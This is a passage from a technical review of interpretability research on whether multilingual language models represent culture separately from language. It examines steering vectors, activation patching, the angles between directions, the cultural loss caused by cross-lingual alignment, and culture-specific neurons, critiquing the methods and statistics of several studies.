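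Veselovsky and colleagues also compared the two kinds of contrast by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran a Russian prompt with options labelled A and B, then copied the activation at its last token into a run of the English version, with options labelled 1 and 2. The model should output a letter if the copied activation overwrites the English run, and the number of the Russian option if it only adds a cultural preference. The number of the local option became much more likely when they copied the activation at roughly layers 23 to 30. The same happened, more strongly, when the source prompt stated a country and the target prompt did not.

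The two effects peak in the same layers, which suggests that a prompt's language and a stated country affect the answer through a shared mechanism. A simpler explanation is also possible because the translated prompt keeps the options in the same order. The copied activation could represent "the second option" with no cultural content, and the English run would then produce the label 2. Reversing the order of the options in one of the two prompts would distinguish these explanations.

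### Turkish, local, or just not American?

Veselovsky and colleagues call the average of the other countries' directions a universal culture vector. They propose that it makes the model answer as people do where the prompt's language is spoken. Steering with this vector scores 4 to 16 points higher than no steering for every country in the table. Outside the United States, though, a vector that encoded only "not American" could produce the same improvement.

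The American questions can help distinguish a vector that means "answer locally" from one that means "not American". Adding the first to English prompts should make the answers more American, while adding the second should make them less so. With two answer options, the universal vector worked best on American questions at a strength of −2. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore had to subtract it to get American answers, as we would expect of a "not American" vector.

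With five options, one from each country, the result was the opposite. The best strength was now +2, and adding the vector raised American answers from 21.9 to 37.1 per cent. A direction that only steered away from the United States couldn't do that. The layer and strength were chosen as the best of several, so part of the rise may be luck, but 15 points is probably too much for luck alone. The vector may well contain both tendencies, with their effects depending on the question format.

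To the extent that the vector means "answer locally", the language of the prompt, not the vector, determines the country. Language and culture clearly interact here rather than combining additively.

The five-option test also shows how much each country's own direction adds beyond this general effect. For Bangladesh, local answers rose from 41.8 per cent without steering to 53.7 per cent with the universal vector and 71.9 per cent with the country's own direction. For the United States, they reached 59.6 per cent with its own direction. The advantage over the universal vector is much larger for these two countries than for Turkey, France and Russia, so the same method yields directions with substantial country-specific content for some countries and almost none for others. All the steered results remain far below the 84 to 91 per cent reached when the prompt names the country.

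### What the steered model writes

Free-text answers can show whether a culture direction changes the language of the output. Multiple-choice answers can't, because the model only has to repeat an option from the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues asked Gemma in English to describe a traditional dance and added each country's direction at layer 25 with a strength of 2. The model always answered in English, describing the cancan with the French direction, the khorovod (a circle dance) with the Russian one, and the square dance with the American one.

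The mistakes are more informative. The Turkish direction produced the dabke, a dance the model placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. When the request was for a local recipe, the same direction produced muhammara, which the model called a Syrian dip. The Bangladesh direction produced Bharatanatyam, a dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. If the Turkish direction mostly encoded the Turkish language, any effect it had should lead toward Turkey, not toward Arabic-speaking places. Likewise, Bengali is not the language of Tamil Nadu. These directions seem to represent a broad region, something like the Middle East or South Asia, but not a clear country or language.

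The few published examples are weak evidence, and Veselovsky and colleagues did not count how often steered outputs stayed in the intended language. They did evaluate free text on a larger scale, using 24 writing tasks with 30 samples each. Naming the country in the prompt made a model's samples more similar, and steering mostly avoided this. For Turkish, the average similarity between samples was 0.396 without any cue, 0.411 with steering and 0.434 with the country named.

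GPT-4o, as judge, also rated the steered texts as more faithful to the culture than the explicitly prompted ones in every language but Turkish, although the difference is clearly larger than the margins of error only in Bengali. The claim that steering is more faithful than naming the country depends on the judgments of GPT-4o alone, which had trouble with Japanese pumpkins, because no one from the five countries read the texts.

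Steering with the English stated-country directions at layer 25 and a strength of 2 also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many academic subjects, by 2 to 4 points from 68.8 per cent. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points from 65.1 per cent. It fell most in categories like misinformation, the paranormal and superstitions, and barely changed on health questions.

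Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that the directions disturb an American default that such questions depend on. That would be a cultural side effect, but the American direction, which should have reinforced the default, also lowered TruthfulQA scores by nearly 8 points. Most of the loss may therefore come from pushing an activation this far in any direction. Some of the categories are also very small (misinformation has 12 questions), so the pattern across them could easily change with more data.

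### Steering culture with a language direction

Al Ghussin and colleagues instead used vectors from the parallel FLORES sentences, which should encode little besides language. They tested these vectors on SemEval-2026 Task 7, a public competition on everyday knowledge about different regions. In the multiple-choice track, the questions are in English and each of the four options comes from a different country or region. In the short-answer track, the model replies in the language of the question, and its answer must match one that human annotators gave.

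For the competition, the team steered Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, at layer 26. Their system scored 86.96 per cent in the multiple-choice track and came 7th of 17 teams, almost 10 points behind the winner. A corrupted file kept their short answers out of the ranking. We can learn almost nothing about steering from the official score, because the team entered no unsteered system for comparison and the prompt stated which region the answer was for. The system did best on Ecuador, with 97.5 per cent, and scored 94.9 per cent on Mexico with the same Spanish vector.

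The team afterwards compared steered and unsteered models, covering six models, two prompts, three strengths and every layer. The best regional gain was about 1.5 percentage points, but the average gain for a given configuration stayed below half a point because steering at most layers changed nothing. Results for some regions got worse. At the higher strengths, steering in the early layers substantially lowered accuracy in most of the models.

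No layer was reliably good. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best layers were 2 and 3 on multiple choice, depending on the prompt, and 7 and 8 on short answers, although the team had chosen layer 26 from the development data. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best multiple-choice layer was 25 with one prompt and 8 with the other, and for Qwen3-32B it was 23 and 55. With average effects under half a point and several dozen layers to choose from, some layer will look helpful by chance, and chance would produce roughly this much scatter.

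Naming the region and language in the prompt usually helped with multiple choice, while a generic prompt was often better for short answers. Some of this difference is an artefact of scoring. When the model was asked for a popular amusement-park snack in Azerbaijan, it gave only the name of a pastry under the generic prompt, but wrote a whole sentence about pakhlava under the prompt that named the region and language. A whole sentence is less likely to match an annotator's answer, even if it is true. A change in score after steering could also come from a change in answer length.

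To test whether the language information in the vectors mattered, Al Ghussin and colleagues replaced them with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors had effects close to zero, while the effects of the language vectors were more spread out and included some clear losses. They conclude that the language vectors do something specific but not reliably useful. However, they averaged the random results over four draws and had only one language vector for each case. An average of four independent results varies about half as much as a single result, so the random effects would have been less spread out even if both kinds of vector were equally meaningless. Averaging explains the large losses less well than it explains the general difference in spread.

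### Why the null result is weaker than it looks

The small gains suggest that language and culture are nearly separate, since changing one hardly affects the other, but several features of the experiment could produce the same result even if the two overlapped a good deal.

Al Ghussin and colleagues scaled each vector to a length of 1 before adding it, and their preferred strength was also 1. Activations in large models are usually far longer than that, and they tend to grow from layer to layer as each layer adds to the residual stream. Adding a vector of fixed length therefore causes a larger relative change in the early layers and almost none in the late ones. This might be why the best layers for Qwen2.5-72B were so early, even though *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the language of a model's output, locates most language-specific structure in later layers. Veselovsky and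 colleagues instead added difference vectors without normalizing them, at up to twice their original length. We can't compare the two effects without knowing how far each added vector moved the activation.

There was also hardly any gap for a language vector to close. The cultural prompt names the region, and the questions often do too, as with those about sports in Ireland and snacks in Azerbaijan. In the other study's terms, this is explicit prompting, which already brings Gemma 2 9B to nearly 90 per cent. A language vector could at most repeat a hint given in the prompt. It might help with implicit prompts, but Al Ghussin and colleagues did not test it on those.

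The vectors also didn't always match the language of the region. FLORES lacks many regional varieties, so the team used the nearest substitute: Kabyle, a Berber language, for Arabic questions about Algeria; Malay for Chinese questions about Singapore; and Sinhala for Tamil questions about Sri Lanka. In the Sri Lankan case, the model had to answer in Tamil while the vector pushed it towards Sinhala. Losses in such regions therefore may not mean that language vectors harm cultural knowledge.

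The gains may also come from better language processing rather than cultural knowledge. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* reports that language vectors improve accuracy on mathematical reasoning and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, neither of which involves culture. A model that processes a language better will probably also answer a few more cultural questions correctly. A gain of 1.5 points can be attributed to culture only if the same vector doesn't produce the same gain on culturally neutral questions.

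### How much of a culture direction is language?

Whether a culture direction mostly encodes the language depends mainly on the contrast used to compute it. For directions computed from a stated country, there is fairly good evidence that it doesn't. These directions work in languages that weren't used to compute them, they change the content of English text without changing its language in the published examples, and their errors cross language boundaries. What they encode is often less specific than "Turkey" and seems to be a mixture of a broad region, a push towards local answers in general and, when there are only two options, a push away from American ones.

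The suspicion that a culture direction mostly encodes language remains much stronger for directions derived from translations. They steer poorly, and an average over other countries steers at least as well. Neither study measured what share of these directions is language. Han and colleagues later measured the angle between a stated-country direction and a language direction, reusing the context vector. The FLORES results suggest that language vectors may have some cultural effect, but it is too small and mixed for me to treat as evidence either way. A more direct comparison would add the FLORES vectors, scaled to the same length as the culture directions, to Veselovsky and colleagues' two-option questions without a country in the prompt.

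The evidence for the positive findings is also limited. All of the experiments on steering towards cultures used one 9-billion-parameter model from 2024 and five languages, mostly with a choice between two options. The explicit–implicit gap was smaller in the larger models, so steering may have less of a gap to close in current models, or they may organise the same information differently. The language vectors were tested more widely, on six models and dozens of regions, but those models are also open, and most are small by present standards.

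A more basic limit, which Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge, is that they assign one country to each language. In their benchmark, the local answer to a French question is always from France, not Senegal or Quebec, and the local answer to a Bengali question is always from Bangladesh, although tens of millions of people speak Bengali in India. A direction for France and a direction for "wherever people speak French" would therefore get the same score. In the dance example, the direction for Bangladesh did drift to India. Steering worked least well in French, which has native speakers on several continents, but with one country per language the benchmark can't show whether that is why.

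## How far apart are language and culture directions, and at which layers?

The angle between a culture direction and a language direction in the same model shows more directly than steering results how much of the culture direction is language. Han and colleagues computed this angle at every layer of one model to decide where to steer. Said and Shock computed a direction for a single cultural contrast separately in each of several languages, then compared those directions. The two measurements can disagree, because a culture direction might be orthogonal to the language direction and still change from one language to the next.

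### What a model loses when its languages move closer together

Multilingual models often answer a question correctly in English but wrongly in Korean. Cross-lingual alignment methods are meant to close this gap by making the activations for a text and its translation more alike. Han and colleagues suspected that this also removes useful information. If a Greek question ends up with nearly the same activation as its English translation, that activation contains less evidence that the user may live in Greece.

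They score each method on two axes, which they call the transfer-localization plane. Transfer is the change in accuracy on Global MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions translated into many languages. Localization is the change in accuracy on BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge about particular countries, with the country removed from each question. They say a method causes "cultural erasure" if it improves transfer but reduces localization.

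The model was the pretrained version of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 48 layers. The six languages were Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic, and the correct answers on BLEnD came from Spain, Indonesia, South Korea, Greece, China and Algeria. Three of the alignment methods involve training:

- MIST trains on 6,000 English instructions and responses translated into the six languages.
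- MidAlign alternates this with a second objective, which makes translations more similar at layer 24 and unrelated sentences less similar.
- CLO trains the model to prefer a response in the language of the question to the same response in another language.

The fourth method adds the English direction at layer 20. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Global MMLU | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
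| No alignment | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| MIST | 59.7 (+0.9) | 46.9 (−0.7) |
| MidAlign | 61.2 (+2.3) | 45.0 (−2.7) |
| CLO | 60.8 (+1.9) | 44.3 (−3.4) |
| English steering | 59.1 (+0.3) | 47.0 (−0.6) |

On average, all four methods improved transfer and reduced localization, but the losses varied widely between languages. CLO lost 7.2 points in Arabic and only 0.7 in Chinese, while MidAlign lost 6.1 in Greek and 0.2 in Spanish.

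Bringing the languages together may not have caused the whole loss. The training data consisted of English conversations and their translations, so the model also learned to answer Greek questions with content written for English speakers. MIST used the same conversations and lost little, but Han and colleagues trained it with a learning rate ten times lower than the one they used for MidAlign and CLO. Some of the extra gain and loss from those two methods may therefore come from the higher learning rate. English steering involves no training, so it avoids both problems, and its loss was the smallest of the four.

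Researchers also disagree about whether an answer should follow the language of the question. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) treats cultural differences between a model's answers in different languages as an inconsistency to reduce. The Arabic questions show why someone might take this view, since an answer that is right for Egypt counts as wrong because the benchmark's correct answers are the Algerian ones.

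### Steering at two layers

Han and colleagues wanted to know whether steering could restore the lost localization. They used the English vector described earlier, built from 100 Global MMLU questions and their translations, and a second vector, the local vector. They built the local vector following Veselovsky and colleagues' stated-country method, using 100 BLEnD questions in each language, each with and without its country named.

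In the MIST model, they measured the angle θ between the two vectors at each layer and converted it to a score:

S = 90 − |θ − 90|

The score is 90 when the vectors are at right angles and 0 when they point in the same or opposite directions. The score was low in the shallow layers and rose with depth to a peak at layer 28. Han and colleagues then added each vector alone at different layers. The English vector improved results on Global MMLU most at layer 20, and the local vector improved results on BLEnD most at layer 28. They chose these layers using held-out questions, and results on the test questions followed a similar pattern.

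"Surgical steering" adds the English vector at layer 20 and the local vector at layer 28 in the same run. The next table gives average accuracies for three of the models, with Global MMLU first and BLEnD second in each cell.

| Steering | No alignment | MIST | CLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.86 / 47.64 | 59.74 / 46.90 | 60.79 / 44.28 |
| English vector at 20 | 59.14 / 47.04 | 59.90 / 46.45 | 61.11 / 42.98 |
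| Local vector at 20 | 58.87 / 48.71 | 59.60 / 48.12 | 60.79 / 45.41 |
| Local vector at 28 | 59.16 / 55.27 | 59.83 / 54.53 | 60.79 / 51.86 |
| Both (surgical) | 59.39 / 55.44 | 60.07 / 54.37 | 60.97 / 50.94 |

Nearly all of the improvement on BLEnD comes from adding the local vector at layer 28. Also adding the English vector raises scores on Global MMLU by about 0.2 points. On BLEnD, it raises the score by 0.2 points in one model and lowers it by 0.2 and 0.9 in the other two. The choice of layer for the local vector matters more, since the vector adds about 1 point at layer 20 and more than 7 at layer 28.

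The gains on Global MMLU are too small to support strong conclusions about transfer. In the model without alignment, the local vector at layer 28 raised the score as much as the English vector did, although the local vector should have no bearing on universal facts. Sampling error on 14,042 questions is about 0.4 points for a single language. Comparing the same questions with and without steering is more precise, but differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points are still weak evidence of where a model keeps universal knowledge.

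### What the local vector recovers

Steering with the local vector at layer 28 adds 7.6 points each to the model without alignment, the MIST model and the CLO model. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment suppresses cultural knowledge and that steering reactivates some of it, but the model without alignment had no such suppression to reverse and gained just as much. More simply, the vector probably supplies a cue that all three models lack about which country the question concerns.

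For the same reason, steering doesn't reverse CLO's loss on BLEnD. CLO scores 3.4 points below the model without alignment, both before steering and when both models have the local vector. With surgical steering, the gap grows to 4.5 points. Han and colleagues infer that some cultural nuance is irrecoverable, but one vector's failure to close the gap doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. CLO may have changed only how readily the model infers Greece from a question in Greek. Leaving the country names in the questions would test this, because the gap should then close if only that inference was lost.

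Han and colleagues also looked at the roughly 40 per cent of BLEnD questions that include an American or British answer among the options. All three kinds of training made the model choose that answer more often. Surgical steering reduced the share by up to 4 points but did not return the trained models to their original level. Even the steered model without alignment chose it 30.2 per cent of the time. They call this high, but random choice among four options would give 25 per cent if only one is American or British, so the remaining bias may be modest.

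The gains also differ by country. In the model without alignment, the local vector at layer 28 added 12.7 points for South Korea but only 2.4 for Algeria. Since the vector comes from questions that name Algeria, the ambiguity of Arabic doesn't explain the small gain. The model may have learned fewer facts about daily life in Algeria, and a steering vector can't supply the missing ones.

### Is a right angle evidence of separation?

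Han and colleagues reason that if the two vectors are at right angles, steering with one should interfere little with the other, and that layer 28 is therefore a good place for localization. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles.

To see why, take two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions and rotate the space until one lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the other. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives this for text embeddings with 384 dimensions. With 4,000 dimensions, about the width of Gemma 3 12B, a typical cosine is 0.016, which puts the two vectors less than one degree from a right angle.

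*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) also uses this figure as a baseline. It compares steering vectors for the same concept computed from text and from images, and counts a cosine as above the baseline only if it exceeds 2/√d. The baseline suits differences between activations better than raw activations. In one of that paper's models, the activations of two random pieces of text had an average cosine of 0.75 in the middle layers, because all activations there share a large common part. Subtracting one activation from another mostly removes that part.

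*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that language vectors are also close to perpendicular to vectors for conciseness and for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. The near-right angle is therefore not specific to culture. We can conclude from a score near 90 at layer 28 that the English and local vectors share little there, but not that the model has a special way of keeping language and culture apart.

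Noise also pushes the measured angle between two vectors towards 90 degrees. Suppose the true cosine between the language and culture directions is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees, and each estimated vector has a cosine of 0.7 with its true direction. If the errors are independent, the measured cosine will be about 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.29, an angle of 73 degrees. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the activation difference for each pair with the average over all pairs, which is a useful check. If most pairs point in quite different directions, the average is a poor summary and its angle to any other vector means little. The local vector at layer 28 can't be pure noise, since it improved BLEnD scores in all six languages. But Han and colleagues estimated it from 100 questions, and the noise could differ between layers.

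The result that most needs an explanation is the low score in the shallow layers, where the vectors are far from perpendicular. The score doesn't distinguish an angle of 60 degrees from one of 120 degrees, since both give 60. The English vector leads from Greek to English. If naming Greece makes a Greek question's activation "more Greek", the local vector should point partly the opposite way, at more than 90 degrees to the English vector, and the two would partly cancel when added at the same layer. At less than 90 degrees, naming Greece would make the activation more like English, and the vectors would reinforce each other. Han and colleagues' two-dimensional plots show both tendencies in the earlier layers.

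The shallow overlap might also have little to do with language or culture. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few coordinates dominated the cosine similarity between activations in the language models of that time. Translating a question out of English usually changes its token count, as does adding "in Greece". If one of the dominant coordinates responds to length, length alone will make the English and local vectors roughly parallel or opposite. Rescaling the coordinates before measuring the angle, as a covariance-adjusted inner product does, would make this less likely.

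Finally, the vectors come from different datasets, one of exam questions (Global MMLU) and one of questions about everyday life (BLEnD). In Han and colleagues' plots, the activations for different languages overlap from about layer 16 to layer 32 on Global MMLU, but on BLEnD they remain apart in the middle layers and only begin to merge deeper in the model. In the layers where the angle matters most, the difference between languages therefore seems to depend on the questions. Computing the English vector from BLEnD questions and their translations would make the comparison with the local vector fairer.

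Even the overlap on Global MMLU is uncertain, because the plots show only the two directions in which activations vary most, and languages that overlap there may be far apart in other directions. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) instead measured the distance from each sentence's activation to the average activations for Spanish, Portuguese and French in a 16-layer model. The three languages formed clear clusters at every depth, including the middle.

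### Why the local vector works at layer 28

The evidence for layer 28 comes from steering, and the angle adds little. Layer 28 is only a little past the middle of a 48-layer model, though Han and colleagues describe the result as showing that the deeper layers encode cultural localization. The best layer for adding a vector is also not necessarily where the model stores cultural knowledge.

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave models scenarios about social norms in 75 countries and sometimes stated a false norm, for instance that people in Indonesia open presents as soon as they receive them. They trained a classifier on the activation just before the answer to predict whether the model would resist the false claim. In Gemma 3 12B, naming the country began to improve the prediction at layers 18 to 22. When they stopped later positions from attending to the stated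 norm in layers 18 to 23 alone, the effect was 86 per cent as large as when they did so in every layer.

Cultural information from the prompt thus seems to reach the answer position around layers 18 to 23. If Han and colleagues took their activations from the last token, as Veselovsky and colleagues did, a local vector from layer 20 would contain only part of this information, and one from layer 28 would contain all of it. The difference between 1 point and 7 points would then reflect when the information arrives, and would not be evidence that middle layers handle universal facts and deeper layers handle culture. This inference combines two experiments that used different prompts. Recomputing the local vector at several token positions would be an easy way to test it.

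All four methods in *CLaS-Bench* place most of Aya Expanse 8B's language-specific information in the later layers, so those layers certainly don't hold only cultural content. Language identity and cultural content are probably both present well past the middle of a model, and they are not separated by layer.

Arif and colleagues also measured how far the activation moves when a prompt names a country. Naming the United States moved it least in all three of their models. Names that moved the activation further tended to improve the answers more, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. A local vector for a country close to the model's default would therefore be shorter and less useful, so steering with the same multiplier for every country changes the activation by different amounts.

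### The same contrast in twelve languages

Said and Shock computed their Africa-versus-West direction separately in English and twelve other languages, using the same templated sentences. The results at layer 19 of 60 in Gemma 4 31B also include two measures that help interpret the angles.

| Language | Angle to English | Classifier accuracy (%) | Similarity of arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 26° | 71 | 0.79 |
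| Finnish | 42° | 55 | 0.69 |
| Wolof | 50° | 38 | 0.58 |
| Quechua | 51° | 51 | 0.50 |
| Songhai | 52° | 38 | 0.56 |
| Amharic | 54° | 54 | 0.75 |
| Hausa | 69° | 44 | 0.68 |
| Igbo | 69° | 33 | 0.63 |
| Somali | 72° | 49 | 0.67 |
| Swahili | 75° | 61 | 0.77 |
| Yoruba | 76° | 26 | 0.60 |
| Zulu | 84° | 40 | 0.63 |

Said and Shock trained the classifier on English activations to tell whether a sentence was about a city, a language, a food or a landmark. They then tested it in the other language, on places and things it had not seen in training. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The last column shows how well the arrangement of sentences matches the English one after the best possible rotation, with 1 as a perfect match.

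The Swahili results are good evidence against the simplest explanation for a large angle, which is that the model understands the language poorly. Swahili is close to Danish on the last two columns, so the model extracts much of the same information from Swahili sentences as from English ones. Yet the Swahili Africa-versus-West direction is 75 degrees from the English one, compared with 26 degrees for Danish. Wolof and Songhai do much worse than Swahili on the classifier but have smaller angles. The differences in angle therefore seem to involve this particular contrast and not just the general quality of the representation. In the additive model, that is an interaction between language and culture.

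Gemma 4 31B has 5,376 dimensions, so the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.014. The 84-degree angle for Zulu corresponds to a cosine of about 0.10, which is small but more than seven times the random level, so even the Zulu and English directions overlap slightly.

The average cosines show how the directions group together at different depths:

| Layer | Among African languages | African languages and controls |
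|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.700 |
| 14 | 0.815 | 0.540 |
| 19 | 0.746 | 0.345 |
| 24 | 0.596 | 0.282 |
| 34 | 0.453 | 0.401 |
| 44 | 0.636 | 0.501 |
| 59 | 0.821 | 0.742 |

The controls are Danish, Finnish and Quechua. If each direction is the sum of a part shared by all the languages, a part shared by the African languages and a part unique to the language, and if the part shared by all is equally large in every language, then the layer 19 figures give each part's share of the squared length. For an African language, about 35 per cent is shared by all the languages, 40 per cent is shared by the African languages and 25 per cent is unique. The African part extends across language families. At layer 19, Niger-Congo languages such as Yoruba and Zulu had an average cosine of 0.767 with Afro-Asiatic languages such as Hausa and Amharic, but only 0.280 with the controls.

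Language family still makes a small difference. Of the three Nigerian languages, Yoruba and Igbo belong to the same family and Hausa to another. At eleven of the twelve layers that Said and Shock sampled, the cosine between the Yoruba and Igbo directions was higher than the average of their cosines with Hausa. But the difference at layer 19 was only about 0.08, compared with 0.40 between the African languages and the controls.

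Around layer 34 the African grouping nearly disappears, and the directions are less alike overall. This is close to the relative depth at which Han and colleagues' local vector worked best in Gemma 3. Veselovsky and colleagues' English culture directions worked well in other languages at similar depths in Gemma 2, although the angles here suggest that such directions would transfer poorly. Their study used languages with far more training data than most of those compared here, and it took directions from the last token of a question instead of averaging over a whole sentence. Said and Shock steered with separate directions computed from English, not with the ones compared here, so nobody knows how much a 75-degree angle would matter in practice.

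### What might produce the African grouping

One possible cause is that the familiar region depends on the language. In English text, Western places are mostly familiar and African places are foreign, while in Swahili text it is more nearly the reverse. Suppose the model represents the African–Western difference as a vector A in both languages, and the difference between familiar and foreign as a vector F of the same length at right angles to A. The English direction would then be A − F and the Swahili one A + F, which are exactly perpendicular even though A is the same in both. This would also put Danish near English and the African languages near one another. The angles of 50 to 54 degrees for Wolof, Songhai and Amharic fit this explanation less well. One test would be to contrast two regions that are foreign to both languages, such as South-East Asia and the Andes. If the explanation is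 right, the angle between Swahili and English should be smaller for that contrast.

The grouping could also come from the languages themselves. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* clustered language vectors from parallel texts in Llama 3.1 8B. As expected, Hindi was closest to Urdu and Catalan to Galician, but Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese also formed a group despite belonging to different families. If a model represents several languages similarly, for whatever reason, a contrast computed in each of them may be similar too.

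The data also have problems. Gemini 3 Pro translated every sentence, and both it and Gemma are Google models. Its translation patterns could appear in all nine African languages and make their directions more alike. Some templates also produce odd sentences. Said and Shock use "is situated in a region with a distinctive physical environment" for Bamako, where it makes sense, but also for couscous. Proper names often stay the same in translation, and in languages that Gemma handles poorly, the direction may mostly reflect these shared names. That might explain why Wolof and Songhai are closer to English than Swahili is. Shared spelling can't be the whole explanation, though, because Amharic uses a different script and its angle to English is similar to those of Wolof and Songhai.

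The statistical tests overstate the evidence because they treat the cosines as independent. Nine African languages form 36 pairs with one another and 27 with the three controls, so all 63 cosines come from only twelve directions, and one unusual direction changes many of them. The p-value of about 0.00000002 at layer 19 is therefore far too small. Said and Shock acknowledge the dependence and treat the tests as descriptive.

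The result was weaker in a second model, Aya Expanse 32B, where Said and Shock compared five African languages with Finnish as the only control. The African directions were clearly more alike at only two of eleven sampled layers, both near the end of the model. The largest difference between the averages was 0.17, compared with 0.40 in Gemma. Six languages are too few for a proper replication, and none of them is among the main training languages of Aya-23, an earlier model in the same series. For now, the African grouping is a finding about one model and one set of translated sentences.

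### Topic vectors from different languages

Contrasts without a home side seem to vary less between languages. Schut and colleagues collected sentences for 72 words, such as "animal" and "water", in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and had native speakers correct them. For each word and language, they computed a topic vector as the difference in mean activations between sentences with the word and a contrasting set. Topic vectors for the same word had a cosine of about 0.8 across languages, an angle of roughly 37 degrees. This angle falls between the values for Danish and Finnish in Said and Shock's table.

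However, the vectors were not identical, and adding the corresponding language vector made them more similar. Since both sides of a French contrast are in French, a remaining French component suggests an interaction between topic and language. This interaction is presumably smaller than the one for Africa and the West, but the models, languages and contrasts all differ, so we can't attribute the difference in size to culture.

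Schut and colleagues also steered with these vectors, adding a topic vector and a vector for the intended output language. They counted an output as a success if it contained the target word and didn't break down into repetition. Across four models, topic vectors computed in English generally worked best, even better than those computed in the output language. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose content words in a space close to English. But English vectors may simply be less noisy. Mixtral, one of the four models, splits an English word from the list into 1.3 tokens on average and a Mandarin word into 3.5, so its activations for the Mandarin word are spread over more positions. Either explanation would also help explain why English stated-country directions worked on Turkish and Russian questions.

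Two vectors with a high cosine similarity may still differ in ways that matter for steering. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared a sentiment vector computed from one language with one computed from several, and used both to steer Gemma 3 in Hausa. The two vectors were very similar overall. But when the method picked the most relevant layers for each vector, only 14 of the 20 layers it picked in total were shared, and the neurons it picked within those shared layers differed considerably. This shows that cosine similarity, which reduces thousands of coordinates to one number, can hide where two vectors differ. It doesn't prove that the vectors act through distinct pathways, as the paper claims, because small differences between vectors can change which neurons pass a cut-off.

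## Do single neurons and sparse features separate culture from language?

A direction combines thousands of coordinates, so it can mix language and culture even if they occupy different parts of the model. If some smaller units responded only to language and others only to culture, a researcher could select only the culture units. The candidates are individual neurons and the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model's activations.

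### Scoring a neuron

A layer's feed-forward network multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number. Each of these intermediate values is a neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke searched four models for neurons that respond mainly to one language or one culture.

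For languages they used an existing score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran each model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language and recorded how often each neuron's value was above zero. Dividing these frequencies by their sum gives shares pₖ that add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of the shares:

LAPE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a neuron is active on 30 per cent of Danish tokens and on 2 per cent of tokens in each of five other languages. These frequencies sum to 0.40, so Danish has a share of 0.75 and each other language 0.05, and the entropy of the shares is about 0.96. A neuron equally active in all six languages would have an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also required each neuron to be active often enough in at least one language, because a neuron active on 0.3 per cent of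 Danish tokens and 0.02 per cent of tokens in each other language would have the same entropy as the first.

Their culture score applies the same calculation to different text, taken from MUREL, a collection of 85.2 million tokens that they assembled from 69 existing datasets. They used 10 million tokens for each of six cultures (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian). MUREL includes proverbs, fairy tales, social norms, survey answers and everyday knowledge, but also dialects, slang and forms of politeness.

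The last step is a set subtraction. For instance, they took the Danish culture neurons, removed every neuron that was also specific to the Danish language, and called the rest "pure" culture neurons.

### The overlap and the effect of switching neurons off

On average, 56.7 per cent of the culture neurons were pure, and the other 43.3 per cent were also specific to the associated language. Namazifard and Galke take this as a sign that culture and language are separable to a considerable degree. But the overlap is also evidence of a close tie, because it is more than 40 times what chance would produce. The language neurons for all six languages together make up only about 1 per cent of a model, so fewer than 1 in 100 randomly chosen neurons would be specific to a given language.

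Both kinds of neuron were concentrated in the upper layers. Llama 2 7B, whose training data was mostly English, had a second cluster near the bottom. The pure culture neurons were fewer but followed the same pattern, so depth doesn't separate them from the language neurons.

Namazifard and Galke set each culture's neurons to zero and measured the model's perplexity on held-out MUREL text from each culture. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Switching off a culture's neurons raised perplexity most on text from that culture, and the pure neurons alone produced about 76.3 per cent of this effect. Perplexity on text from the other cultures barely changed, and switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

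### What six corpora in six languages can't show

A set of Danish-language neurons would produce the same pattern, because switching them off would make Danish text harder to predict without affecting Persian text. MUREL labels its cultures by language code, and its example of a German survey item is in German ("Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben", or "family is important in my life"). The culture score therefore compares texts written in each culture's own language, so language differs along with culture.

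The subtraction step is supposed to remove that difference, but it depends on a cut-off. A neuron that falls just inside the lowest 1 per cent on MUREL and just outside it on Wikipedia counts as pure culture, even if its two scores are nearly identical.

Genre is probably a bigger problem. Wikipedia is encyclopedic prose, while MUREL has dialogue, idioms and slang. A neuron that responds to informal Danish, such as forms of address that an encyclopedia seldom uses, would look like a Danish culture neuron. Genre could also explain why ablating the culture neurons had a larger effect than ablating the language neurons, since Namazifard and Galke selected and tested the culture neurons on the same kind of text.

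The subtraction can also remove too much. Danish Wikipedia presumably covers Danish towns and kings in more detail than Persian Wikipedia does, so a neuron for Danish history could end up in the language set. Both sets then contain some language and some culture, and subtracting one from the other doesn't cleanly separate the two.

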